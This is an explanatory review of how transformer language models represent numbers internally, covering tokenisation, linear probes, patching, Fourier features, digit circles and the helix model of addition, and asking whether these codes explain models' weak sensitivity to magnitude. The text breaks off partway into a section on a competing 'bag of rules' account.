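# How transformers represent numbers, and whether this explains their misjudgements of magnitude

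## How a transformer reads a number, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer. A transformer receives a number as text and converts it into a pattern of activity, a long list of values that later steps of the computation use. A model's number code is the pattern by which it distinguishes one number from another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have described number codes as lines, as scales that crowd large numbers together, and as circles and spirals built from Fourier features. These features are waves that repeat at a fixed interval along the number line.

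A model can add two numbers correctly and still value a benefit to many people hardly more than the same benefit to a few. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, sums of two numbers up to 100 and had it answer without written working. It got 96 per cent of them right. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) had a far stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, advise a household earning $75,000 a year how to vote on a tax for better water quality. Its votes imply a willingness to pay (the highest acceptable price) of $1,155 a year for a one-level improvement in the local watershed, and $1,463 for the same improvement across a region that contains it and is roughly 25 times larger. The rise of only 27 per cent shows low scope sensitivity, the economists' term for how far a valuation responds to the amount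 of the thing valued. This is not clearly a mistake, since a household may well care most about the water nearby.

The way the model stores numbers could plausibly explain its misjudgements of magnitude. If its representations of 1,000 and 100,000 are close together, a valuation computed from them might come out nearly the same for both. But the representations could also be adequate, and the error could come from how the model turns a quantity into a price, or from the human valuations it learned from.

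### From numeral to answer

Someone might tell a model that a new water filter would protect 1,450 people and ask how much a town should pay for it. Before the network processes this prompt, a tokeniser, a fixed procedure outside the network, cuts the text into pieces called tokens. Model families cut numerals differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes how newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits. Alibaba's Qwen models and the early Llamas have one token per digit. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured token counts for two Claude models in September 2026, and the counts are consistent with groups of three digits.

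A comma changes how a tokeniser splits a number. Tokenisers that group digits in threes usually start from the left, so 1450 becomes 145 and 0. In 1,450, the comma is a separate token, so the digits are split into 1 and 450.

| Tokeniser | 1450 | 1,450 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of up to three digits, from the left | 145 / 0 | 1 / , / 450 |
| Single digits | 1 / 4 / 5 / 0 | 1 / , / 4 / 5 / 0 |

The way digits are grouped into tokens can make a large difference to a model's arithmetic. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave GPT-3.5 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers and found 75.6 per cent accuracy without commas and 97.8 per cent with them. Other separators, such as a # sign, worked about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from the grouping of the digits rather than familiarity with commas. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.

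The network then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (an ordered list of values) that it looks up in a table. In Llama-3-8B the list has 4,096 entries. Training sets the values in the table, and as Dutulescu and colleagues stress, nothing in the table's design places the vector for 153 near the vector for 154. Any order the numbers have inside the model must therefore come from the text it was trained on.

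The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each adds two things. Leaving aside some rescaling, the arithmetic is a running sum:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a weight for itself and for every earlier position, with the weights adding up to one, and receives a mixture of what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. A layer computes many such mixtures in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix to get a longer list of values, passes each value through a simple non-linear function (the original transformer set negative values to zero),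 and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across tokens, and MLPs as mainly transforming it.

When a numeral is split into several tokens, only attention can combine them. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activity at the token 145 is exactly the same whether the numeral ends there or continues to 1450 or 145000. The number's size first becomes available at its last token, where researchers usually read it. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, had to deal with this when comparing two models on the same 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. Llama-3 had a single token for 25 of them, while Mistral, a model of similar size, split all 26.

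After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position of the prompt by one more matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, the system picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. So for a sum, the operands have to reach the final position before the model can produce the answer there. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found that in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, attention carries the operands to that position and the MLPs combine them. The model produces a price for the water filter through the same process, so the number 1,450 can influence that price only through the activity it sets off in the network, or through text that the model writes before it answers.

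### Reading the activity and changing it

The most common tool is the linear probe. A researcher runs a model on many prompts containing different numbers, records the residual stream at one layer, and fits a weight for each entry of the vector so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the number in the prompt. The number is linearly readable at that layer if the weighted sum is also close for numbers left out of the fitting, for example about 1,450 for a prompt about 1,450 people. Testing on left-out numbers is essential because a probe with far more weights than numbers can fit almost any data. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights and 26 numbers, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and the fit could not show which layers encoded size. Barez and colleagues also recommend fitting the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and seeing how much better the real one does.

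Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Cacioli averaged the activity for each of the 26 numbers, ran PCA on the averages and checked whether the first direction lined up with the logarithm of the number. Where it does, size is the main thing that distinguishes the 26 patterns. But the largest variation may have nothing to do with the property being studied. For that reason, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used partial least squares, a related method that looks for directions along which the vectors vary with a chosen quantity.

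Both instruments only observe the model's activity, whereas in a causal intervention researchers change it and record what happens to the output. The simplest intervention to picture is patching, which means copying activity from one run of the model into another. Baeumel and colleagues ran GPT-NeoX-20B on 78 + 62 and on 78 + 93. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer replaced the attention output at the last token with the one recorded in the second run. If the probability of 140 falls and that of 171 rises, attention at that layer was carrying the second operand.

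Ablation removes activity from the network. Setting values to zero is a crude method that can push the network into states it never otherwise enters, so researchers often substitute an average. In a sum such as 42 + 20 − 15, Mamidanna and colleagues replaced the vector at each number with its average over many sums that had the same number in the same place. The vector at 42 still carried information about the 42, but nothing specific to the rest of the sum. On sums of three numbers, Llama-3-8B kept nearly all its accuracy when they did this through almost the first half of its layers, so the model did not need to move information between the numbers that early. A narrower kind of ablation removes a single direction, such as one found by a probe, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the output stays the same after an ablation, this is weak evidence that the model ignores the removed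 information, because it may be using a second copy.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activity, at varying strengths. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, and it correctly answered 1902. They then steered the activity at Popper's name along a direction associated with birth years, and the answer moved to 1929, 1957 and 1968 as they increased the strength. Steering also changed the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Both answers rose with stronger steering, but the increases for Zittau were very uneven.

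Almost any large disturbance will change what a network does, so an intervention needs a control. For this, researchers usually apply the same kind of push or removal along randomly chosen directions.

### Four claims about a number code

"The model represents 1,450 on a curve" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study that tests them one by one on arithmetic, separate four claims:

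- Decodability: a number can be recovered from the activity better than chance allows.
- Shape: the activity for different numbers forms a particular figure, such as a line, a circle or a helix (a line joined to one or more circles).
- Ownership: the figure belongs to that number, and is not left over from a related quantity that the model also encodes.
- Causal use: the model's output depends on the figure.

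An accurate probe shows only that a number can be decoded from the model's activations. A linear probe can't determine the shape of the representation because its weighted sum picks out a single direction. If numbers lie along a helix, the probe can read their size off the long axis without detecting the circles. It can also do well on a gently bent curve. To determine the shape, a researcher has to fit several candidate shapes to the same activations and compare them, preferably with a simple smooth curve as a baseline.

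A probe can succeed by reading a quantity related to its target, which is easy to overlook. Kumar and colleagues give the example 23 × 17 = 391. The product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carried 2. A probe for the last digit could succeed by reading the 21, and any circle it found would then represent that partial product, not the last digit. Size is similarly tied to length. A number in the thousands has four digits, and takes four tokens in a model with one token per digit. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 100 takes one more token than 99 in Gemma and Qwen, but the same number in Llama-3. A probe that seems to read size in Qwen might be reading length. Researchers can check by removing the directions that encode related quantities and seeing whether the pattern remains, but this only works for the quantities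 they thought to list.

A probe's weights are fitted separately from the model's, so the probe may read information that the later layers don't use. Suppose two entries in the residual stream both rise with the number of people, but the later layers read only one of them. A probe could recover the number perfectly from the other entry, even though removing that entry would not change the price. This happens in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision transformer that counts objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer although probes recovered little. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that the fitting method can cause the same problem. Ordinary least-squares probes decoded their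 target well, but interventions along the directions they found failed. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, did much better when the strength of the penalty was chosen by how well the interventions worked.

Interventions have a limit too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention supports a claim about the prompts and the output on which it was run, but does not by itself show that the mechanism is the only one or that it operates elsewhere. A patch that turns 140 into 171 is good evidence that the model uses the patched activity to add. To find out whether the same activity also sets the price the model gives for protecting 1,450 people, researchers would have to intervene while the model is producing that price.

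## Numbers stored as positions in repeating cycles

A Fourier feature of a number n, with period T, is a pair of values:

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

The two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Each time n goes up by one, the point moves 1/T of a full turn, so after T steps it is back where it started. With a period of 10, counting from 0 to 37 moves the point through 3.7 turns. This leaves it at 252 degrees, where the cosine is −0.31 and the sine is −0.95. The numbers 7, 47 and 97 give the same point.

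Researchers most often report periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models. The table gives the angles of several numbers on circles with those periods and on one with period 100.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |
| 38 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 136.8° |
| 47 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169.2° |
| 97 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 349.2° |
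| 137 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |

The numbers 37, 47, 97 and 137 have the same angles on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and so would 1,000,007. These angles depend only on the last digit, so they contain no information about size. The period-10 circle would be enough to identify the last digit, but the shorter periods make it easier to read, because 37 and 38 are only 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle but 180 degrees apart on the period-2 circle.

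A period of 100 separates 37 from 47 and 97, but it puts neighbouring numbers close together, so it locates a number only roughly. A model with all four periods can identify every number from 0 to 99, but it cannot tell 37 from 137. Position on the period-100 circle also doesn't track size, since 97 lies closer to 3 than to 80. The circle's cosine falls from 0 to 50 and then rises again, so one cycle can rank numbers by size only across half its period. A model would need a period of at least 290,000 to rank 1,450 people below 145,000 in this way.

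### Short waves and long waves in a trained model

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of these cycles in models trained on ordinary text. In *Successor Heads*, they examined the parts of attention layers that turn a word into the next one in its sequence, such as Monday into Tuesday. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they found ten features that matched the ten possible last digits. The feature for 2 was active for 2, 32 and 172, and also for "February".

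Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, were the first to describe such cycles in pretrained models as Fourier features. They further trained GPT-2-XL, an older open model from OpenAI, to add two numbers, each up to 260, until it got 99.7 per cent of the sums right. Every possible answer was a single token, so multiplying the output of one attention or MLP layer by the model's final matrix gave a score for each answer from 0 to 520. Plotted in order, these scores form a curve. A Fourier transform rewrites the curve as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. Among the short waves, nearly all the strength was at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so researchers call the code sparse.

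For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Waves with long periods raised the scores of all numbers near 108. When Zhou and colleagues added just the five strongest waves in the final scores, the total peaked at 108.

They then removed waves from the layers' outputs, with the dividing line between long and short at a period of about 10.4, and measured how many sums the model still got right:

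| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors are what one would expect if the model stored numbers as positions in cycles. With the long waves removed from the MLPs, answers were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. With the short waves removed from attention, answers were off by less than 6. So the long waves supplied the approximate size of the answer and the short ones its exact remainder. This is causal evidence, but only from one model on one narrow task. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in the open models GPT-J and Phi-2 with no extra training, using four worked examples in the prompt.

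The split between attention and MLPs may be less general than the split between long and short periods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in the newer Llama-3.1-8B to 28 units in one MLP. The units form groups that each compute the sum for a different period, including the short periods.

### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed instead that a model represents 375 on three separate circles, one for each digit. A digit d sits at the point (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)) on its circle. For the units digit, this is the Fourier feature with period 10. The tens circle differs from a circle with period 100. All the numbers from 30 to 39 share one point on the tens circle, and 40 is 36 degrees further on, whereas on a period-100 circle the step from 39 to 40 is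 as small as any other. The digit code doesn't represent 375 as a single quantity, so a later layer would have to work out its size from the digits and their places.

To test this, Levy and Geva fed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000. They fitted a probe for each digit's circle on 1,800 of the numbers and tried the probes on the other 200. They recovered all the digits of a number about 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. When they wrote the numbers in bases other than 10, the same method succeeded around 70 per cent of the time in base 5 and no more than 16 per cent in the rest. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, gave the right number less than 1 per cent of the time.

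That last comparison is a strict test, because neighbouring positions on the big circle are a fifth of a degree apart and only exact hits counted. A probe that decoded 1,450 as 1,460 scored no better than one that decoded it as 12. The result is evidence against an exact whole-value circle, but an approximate one is still quite possible.

Levy and Geva also altered these digit circles inside Llama, which normally completes "375 + 0 =" with 375. At layer 3, they rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should add 5 to that digit and drop any carry. Rotating the 7, for example, should turn it into a 2 and make the answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and about half its answers were at or near it. A comparable shift along a linear value direction produced the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time. The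 digit circles influence the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that later layers also use other information, and Levy and Geva allow that other codes may exist.

Their third line of evidence is the pattern of mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one incorrect digit, often not the last. When the model compared pairs of numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 94 per cent of the time if the units differed, 97 per cent for the tens and 92 per cent for the hundreds. If the model placed both numbers on a scale of size, it should have found a gap of several hundred easier to judge than a gap of 3.

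The addition errors are not conclusive evidence for digit circles, though, because a code made of waves will also produce them whenever its long waves are blurred. When Zhou and colleagues removed long waves, they got the same kind of error, with answers off by 10, 50 or 100 but the last digit correct.

One circle for each digit also seems too simple. Feucht and colleagues recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from Llama-3.1-8B while it added. A period-2 feature separates odd numbers from even ones, which no weighted sum of the units circle's two coordinates can do, because odd and even digits alternate around that circle. The model must therefore hold something in addition to the digit circles.

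All six of those periods divide 100, so none of them distinguishes 14 from 114, and this ambiguity appeared in the model's answers. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama which month comes six months after August, which it works out by adding 6 and 8, and then copied the relevant activity into an unrelated sum. This made 14 a more probable answer, as expected, but also raised the probability of 114, occasionally above that of 14. They suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds when it counts months because those calculations never require them.

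### A wave that later layers may be unable to use

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same periods in a much wider range of systems than the few transformers covered by the studies so far. It measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 rise and fall together at each period. It found spikes, meaning periods that stand out from their neighbours, at 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in several kinds of recurrent network (which read text token by token and carry a running memory), and in classical word embeddings (simple tables of word vectors that predate large language models). The spikes even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write 50 and 100 more often than 47 and 103, so the count rises and falls in tens.

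A spike that comes from word counts alone is not much of a number code. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear classifier could sort the embeddings by last digit. Such a classifier computes one weighted sum for each of the ten digits and picks the highest. They proved that some strength at period 10, or at a whole fraction of it such as 5 or 2, is necessary for this. Without it, the average embedding is the same for every last digit and the classifier can only guess. But no amount of strength is sufficient. Their proof uses embeddings with a single entry:

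e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n with its last digit removed)

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, then 37 becomes 35.09, 47 becomes 35.12 and 38 becomes 40.09. Numbers with the same last digit sit in a tight bunch, and a linear classifier can separate the bunches by cutting the line between them. If B is 31 instead, 37 becomes 128 and 47 becomes 159, and between them there is one number with each of the other nine endings. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, so it gets only about 11 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The strength at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A, but the larger B hides the last digit by spreading the numbers out by size.

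The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. For some models, they altered the text or limited how much of it the model could use at once. The scores below show how accurately the last digit can be read from the embedding, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training.

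| Model and training | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon | 85.4 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 72.1 |
| Transformer, Muon, one number in view at a time | 45.0 |
| Transformer, Muon, two tokens in view at a time | 40.6 |
| Transformer, Muon, numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Transformer, Muon, every number replaced at random | about 0 |
| Mamba-2 (a recent recurrent network), Muon | 76.7 |
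| Mamba-2, AdamW | 80.1 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network), AdamW | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |

All of these models had the spikes. The LSTM's spike at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, yet a number's last digit could not be read from the LSTM. Random replacement preserved how often each number appeared but destroyed every other pattern, so frequency alone is enough to produce the spikes but not a readable last digit. For the digit to be readable, a model must also learn which words and other numbers each number appears with. Adding residual connections, the running sum that transformers use, made the last digit partly readable in the LSTM. Neither optimiser was better for every design.

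In a separate experiment, models were trained only on addition problems, and the results depended on tokenisation. When the numbers ran to nine digits and the tokeniser split them into groups of three, the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read from the models almost perfectly, but when every number fitted into one token, accuracy stayed near chance. Split numbers require the model to carry between groups. To add 700 and 800 in the last group, for example, it has to output 500 and carry 1. It must therefore learn addition that wraps round at 1,000, which is well suited to positions on a circle, whereas sums that fit into one token don't require wrapping. Training on numbers in base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead, which links the periods to the base in which the numbers are written.

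These results weaken any study that infers from the spectrum alone that a model uses a periodic code. They weaken the filtering experiments of Zhou and colleagues less, because those experiments altered the periodic components and the model's answers changed. In full-scale models, the last digit can usually be decoded. Fu and colleagues' probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in eight such models, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

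### Shared waves, and what happens when they are strengthened

If the periods come from written numbers, models from different developers should represent numbers in much the same way. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest waves in the number embeddings were the same in all eight. Distances between number embeddings also matched across models far better than distances between the embeddings of other words, though the Phi models matched less well. Within a model, a probe fitted at one middle layer could read numbers from the other middle layers. Štefánik and colleagues call the representations broadly interchangeable based on these comparisons, but they did not transplant number embeddings from one model into another.

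At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, used a probe built from sine waves to read almost every number from 0 to 999 from the embeddings of most models it tested. The probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly resemble waves. That model still got 99.95 per cent of additions right, so good arithmetic does not require clear waves in the embeddings. The later comparison left out models above 30 billion parameters, so it did not include OLMo 2 32B.

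When a model represents numbers as waves, correcting the embeddings that don't fit the pattern can reduce its errors. In Llama 3 1B, the probe used by Kadlčík and colleagues gave the wrong number for only four embeddings, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted these four until the probe decoded them correctly, which made them fit the pattern of the others. On problems involving those numbers, the model's error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent for addition and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent for multiplication.

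In a similar experiment on answers, Štefánik and colleagues took calculations that a model got wrong and moved its activity at a late layer towards the wave pattern for the correct result. At the best layer and strength, this corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors. The experiment tests whether the output depends on the pattern, but it isn't a way to make a model more accurate, because someone has to know the right answer beforehand.

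Another of their findings bears more directly on misjudgement. Llama 3.2 3B got most of the divisions wrong, but in 94 per cent of those failures a probe could recover the correct result from at least one layer. Counting a success at any layer overstates the probe's accuracy, but the finding still suggests that a model can contain the right quantity without producing it.

### Why text produces waves

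Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence that the waves come from training on text. They trained GPT-2-small on addition from random initial weights, and it reached 54 per cent accuracy. When they used number embeddings from a model trained on text and kept those fixed, it reached 100 per cent.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical reason, which they worked out for classical word embeddings. These learn only from how often words occur near each other. For words i and j the relevant quantity is approximately

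M(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two occur close together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Take the twelve months, and suppose that M depends only on how far apart two months are, so that June goes with August as often as October goes with December. Each row of the table of M is then the row above it shifted by one place. A standard result in algebra states that any such table breaks down into sine and cosine waves, and word embeddings consist of the strongest components of the table. So the months end up on a circle. Years do not wrap round, and the same argument puts them on an open curve with ripples.

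The theory also predicts which waves dominate. If the association between words fades exponentially with distance, a wave of frequency k has amplitude

√( 2σ / (1 + σ²k²) )

where σ sets how quickly the association fades. The amplitude shrinks as k grows, so the slowest waves are the strongest. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in large language models. The circle of months even survived when they deleted every joint occurrence of two months from the statistics, because words like "ski" and "beach" also carry the season.

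They tested months, years and places, and mention number lines only as another case where the theory should hold. For numbers, the theory would predict strong slow waves, which matches what Cacioli measured: differences in the logarithm of size accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in how far apart the activity patterns lie, and differences in the number of digits for 8 to 15 per cent. The theory does not explain the spikes at 2, 5 and 10. Those require something in the text that recurs every ten numbers, and round numbers are the obvious candidate. But round numbers break the assumption of the proof, since 50 appears in different contexts from 47, so the explanation for the spikes has to come from the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

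Karkada and colleagues proved that a weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a position along a line, with a squared error roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves. A linear probe can therefore recover a number's size from embeddings made only of waves, as long as the slowest wave does not repeat within the range of numbers.

### Numbers longer than one token

Most of this evidence concerns numbers below 1,000. Costs and populations are often far larger and are written as several tokens. Fu and colleagues tested numbers up to 999,999 in seven models. They could still read the remainder on division by 1,000 from the last token, with scores between 88 and 99, but scores for the remainder on division by 7, which depends on every digit, were at chance.

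Štefánik and colleagues tested numbers up to 10^18 in news text, using the small model Llama 3.2 1B. Their probe recovered the token just before the last one 99 per cent of the time. For numbers of more than three tokens (a billion and above), accuracy dropped quickly, and it was close to zero for the fifth token back. The earliest tokens determine how large a number is. Attention can still fetch them from their own positions, but in this model the activity at the end of a very long numeral mostly encodes its lower-order digits.

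## The number helix and how models add

Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 identify a number below 100 but do not track its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models combine these circles with a straight line, with larger numbers further along it. The result is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They also proposed that models add by turning the circles, much like adding hours on a clock face.

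### A line joined to four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three open models of six to eight billion parameters. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. Most of the detailed analysis is on GPT-J, because its MLPs are simpler.

After GPT-J's first layer, the residual stream showed both parts of the proposed code. A Fourier transform found strong waves at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and PCA on the numbers from 0 to 99 found a leading direction along which they lay almost in a straight line. That direction jumps at 100, so GPT-J seems to keep three-digit numbers in a different region, and the helix describes only numbers below 100. The formula for the vector at the token for a number a is

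h(a) ≈ C × B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

For 37, the nine values in B are 37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68 and 0.73. The matrix C turns them into a vector of 4,096 entries. To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded the vectors at the first number of each sum, reduced them to 100 dimensions with PCA, fitted the weights by linear regression and mapped the result back to full size. They chose the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 themselves because the waves with those periods were strong, and 100 also because people write numbers in base 10.

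They used patching to test whether the model uses the helix. When GPT-J is computing 12 + 25, for example, they would replace the vector at 12 with the vector that the helix formula gives for 37. If the formula captures what the model uses, the logit of 62, the answer to 37 + 25, should rise. They compared the helix with the real vector for 37, the real vector reduced to its nine leading principal components, the circles alone, and a polynomial (a smooth curve built from nine powers of a). The table shows how much each substitute raised the correct answer's logit at its best layer, as a percentage of the rise that the real vector produced.

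| Task | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

The helix did better than PCA on sums. PCA is a demanding baseline because it starts from the real vector, whereas the helix uses only the formula. The result also held for numbers left out of the fitting, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's directions from the residual stream, this impaired addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

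PCA did better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, so GPT-J must represent something about numbers that these tasks use and the helix formula omits. The multiplication task is the most relevant to judgements of magnitude, because valuing a benefit at a fixed rate per person also means multiplying by a constant. On that task the helix achieved only 66 per cent of the real vector's effect, and a smooth curve did almost as well.

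The straight line contributes little to exact addition. Removing it reduces the helix's effect only from 86 to 82 per cent of the real vector's effect, because the period-100 circle already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position.

### Adding by turning the circles

On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle θa = 2πa/T, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The model holds only the cosine and sine of each angle, so it would need the angle-addition identities:

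cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

For the sum 37 + 25, the number 37 sits at 252° on the period-10 circle, with cosine −0.31 and sine −0.95, and 25 sits at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0.

cosine of the sum = (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31

sine of the sum = (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95

These are the coordinates of 72°. The angles add to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. At 36° per digit, 72° represents the digit 2. A full turn doesn't change the position on the circle, so the last digit is correct without carrying. The other parts of the helix narrow down the rest of the answer.

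| Part of the helix | 37 | 25 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| Period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | ends in 2 |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 62, or 162 |
| Line | 37 | 25 | 62 | about 62 |

The line matters more once answers pass 100, because sums such as 55 and 155 share a position on all four circles and differ only in their position on the line.

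Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on tiny transformers trained on addition that wraps round. They traced it through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. The model forms a helix for each number at that number's own token.
2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the final position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
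4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The main evidence for the third step is that a nine-value helix for a + b describes the activity at the final position very well. At some layers, patching in this helix worked better than patching in 27 principal components. Addition involves only a small part of the network. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, the units that compute the parallel mixtures in each attention layer, 20 accounted for 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect. About 1 per cent of the neurons (the entries in an MLP's longer internal list) were enough for the model to get 80 per cent of the sums right.

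Nobody has yet seen the model multiply the cosines and sines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step when they looked for it. They point out that some small transformers use the same kind of circles but add with a different method, called Pizza, so finding circles is not enough to tell which algorithm a model runs. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, which suggests that Llama partly uses another method.

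Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors, and it fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But when they added numbers by adding their positions on the line and taking the nearest number, they were right less than 20 per cent of the time for answers below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a slight error gives the wrong one, whereas they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. Exact sums therefore need the circles, but the line could be good enough for rough judgements of size, which need less precision.

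GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. When it answered with a wrong number, that number was exactly 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28 per cent. The final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. Failure to carry was not the cause, because answers 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry.

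### A bag of simple rules

In a competing account, models do arithmetic without any general procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) examined single neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models during addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the models' behaviour.

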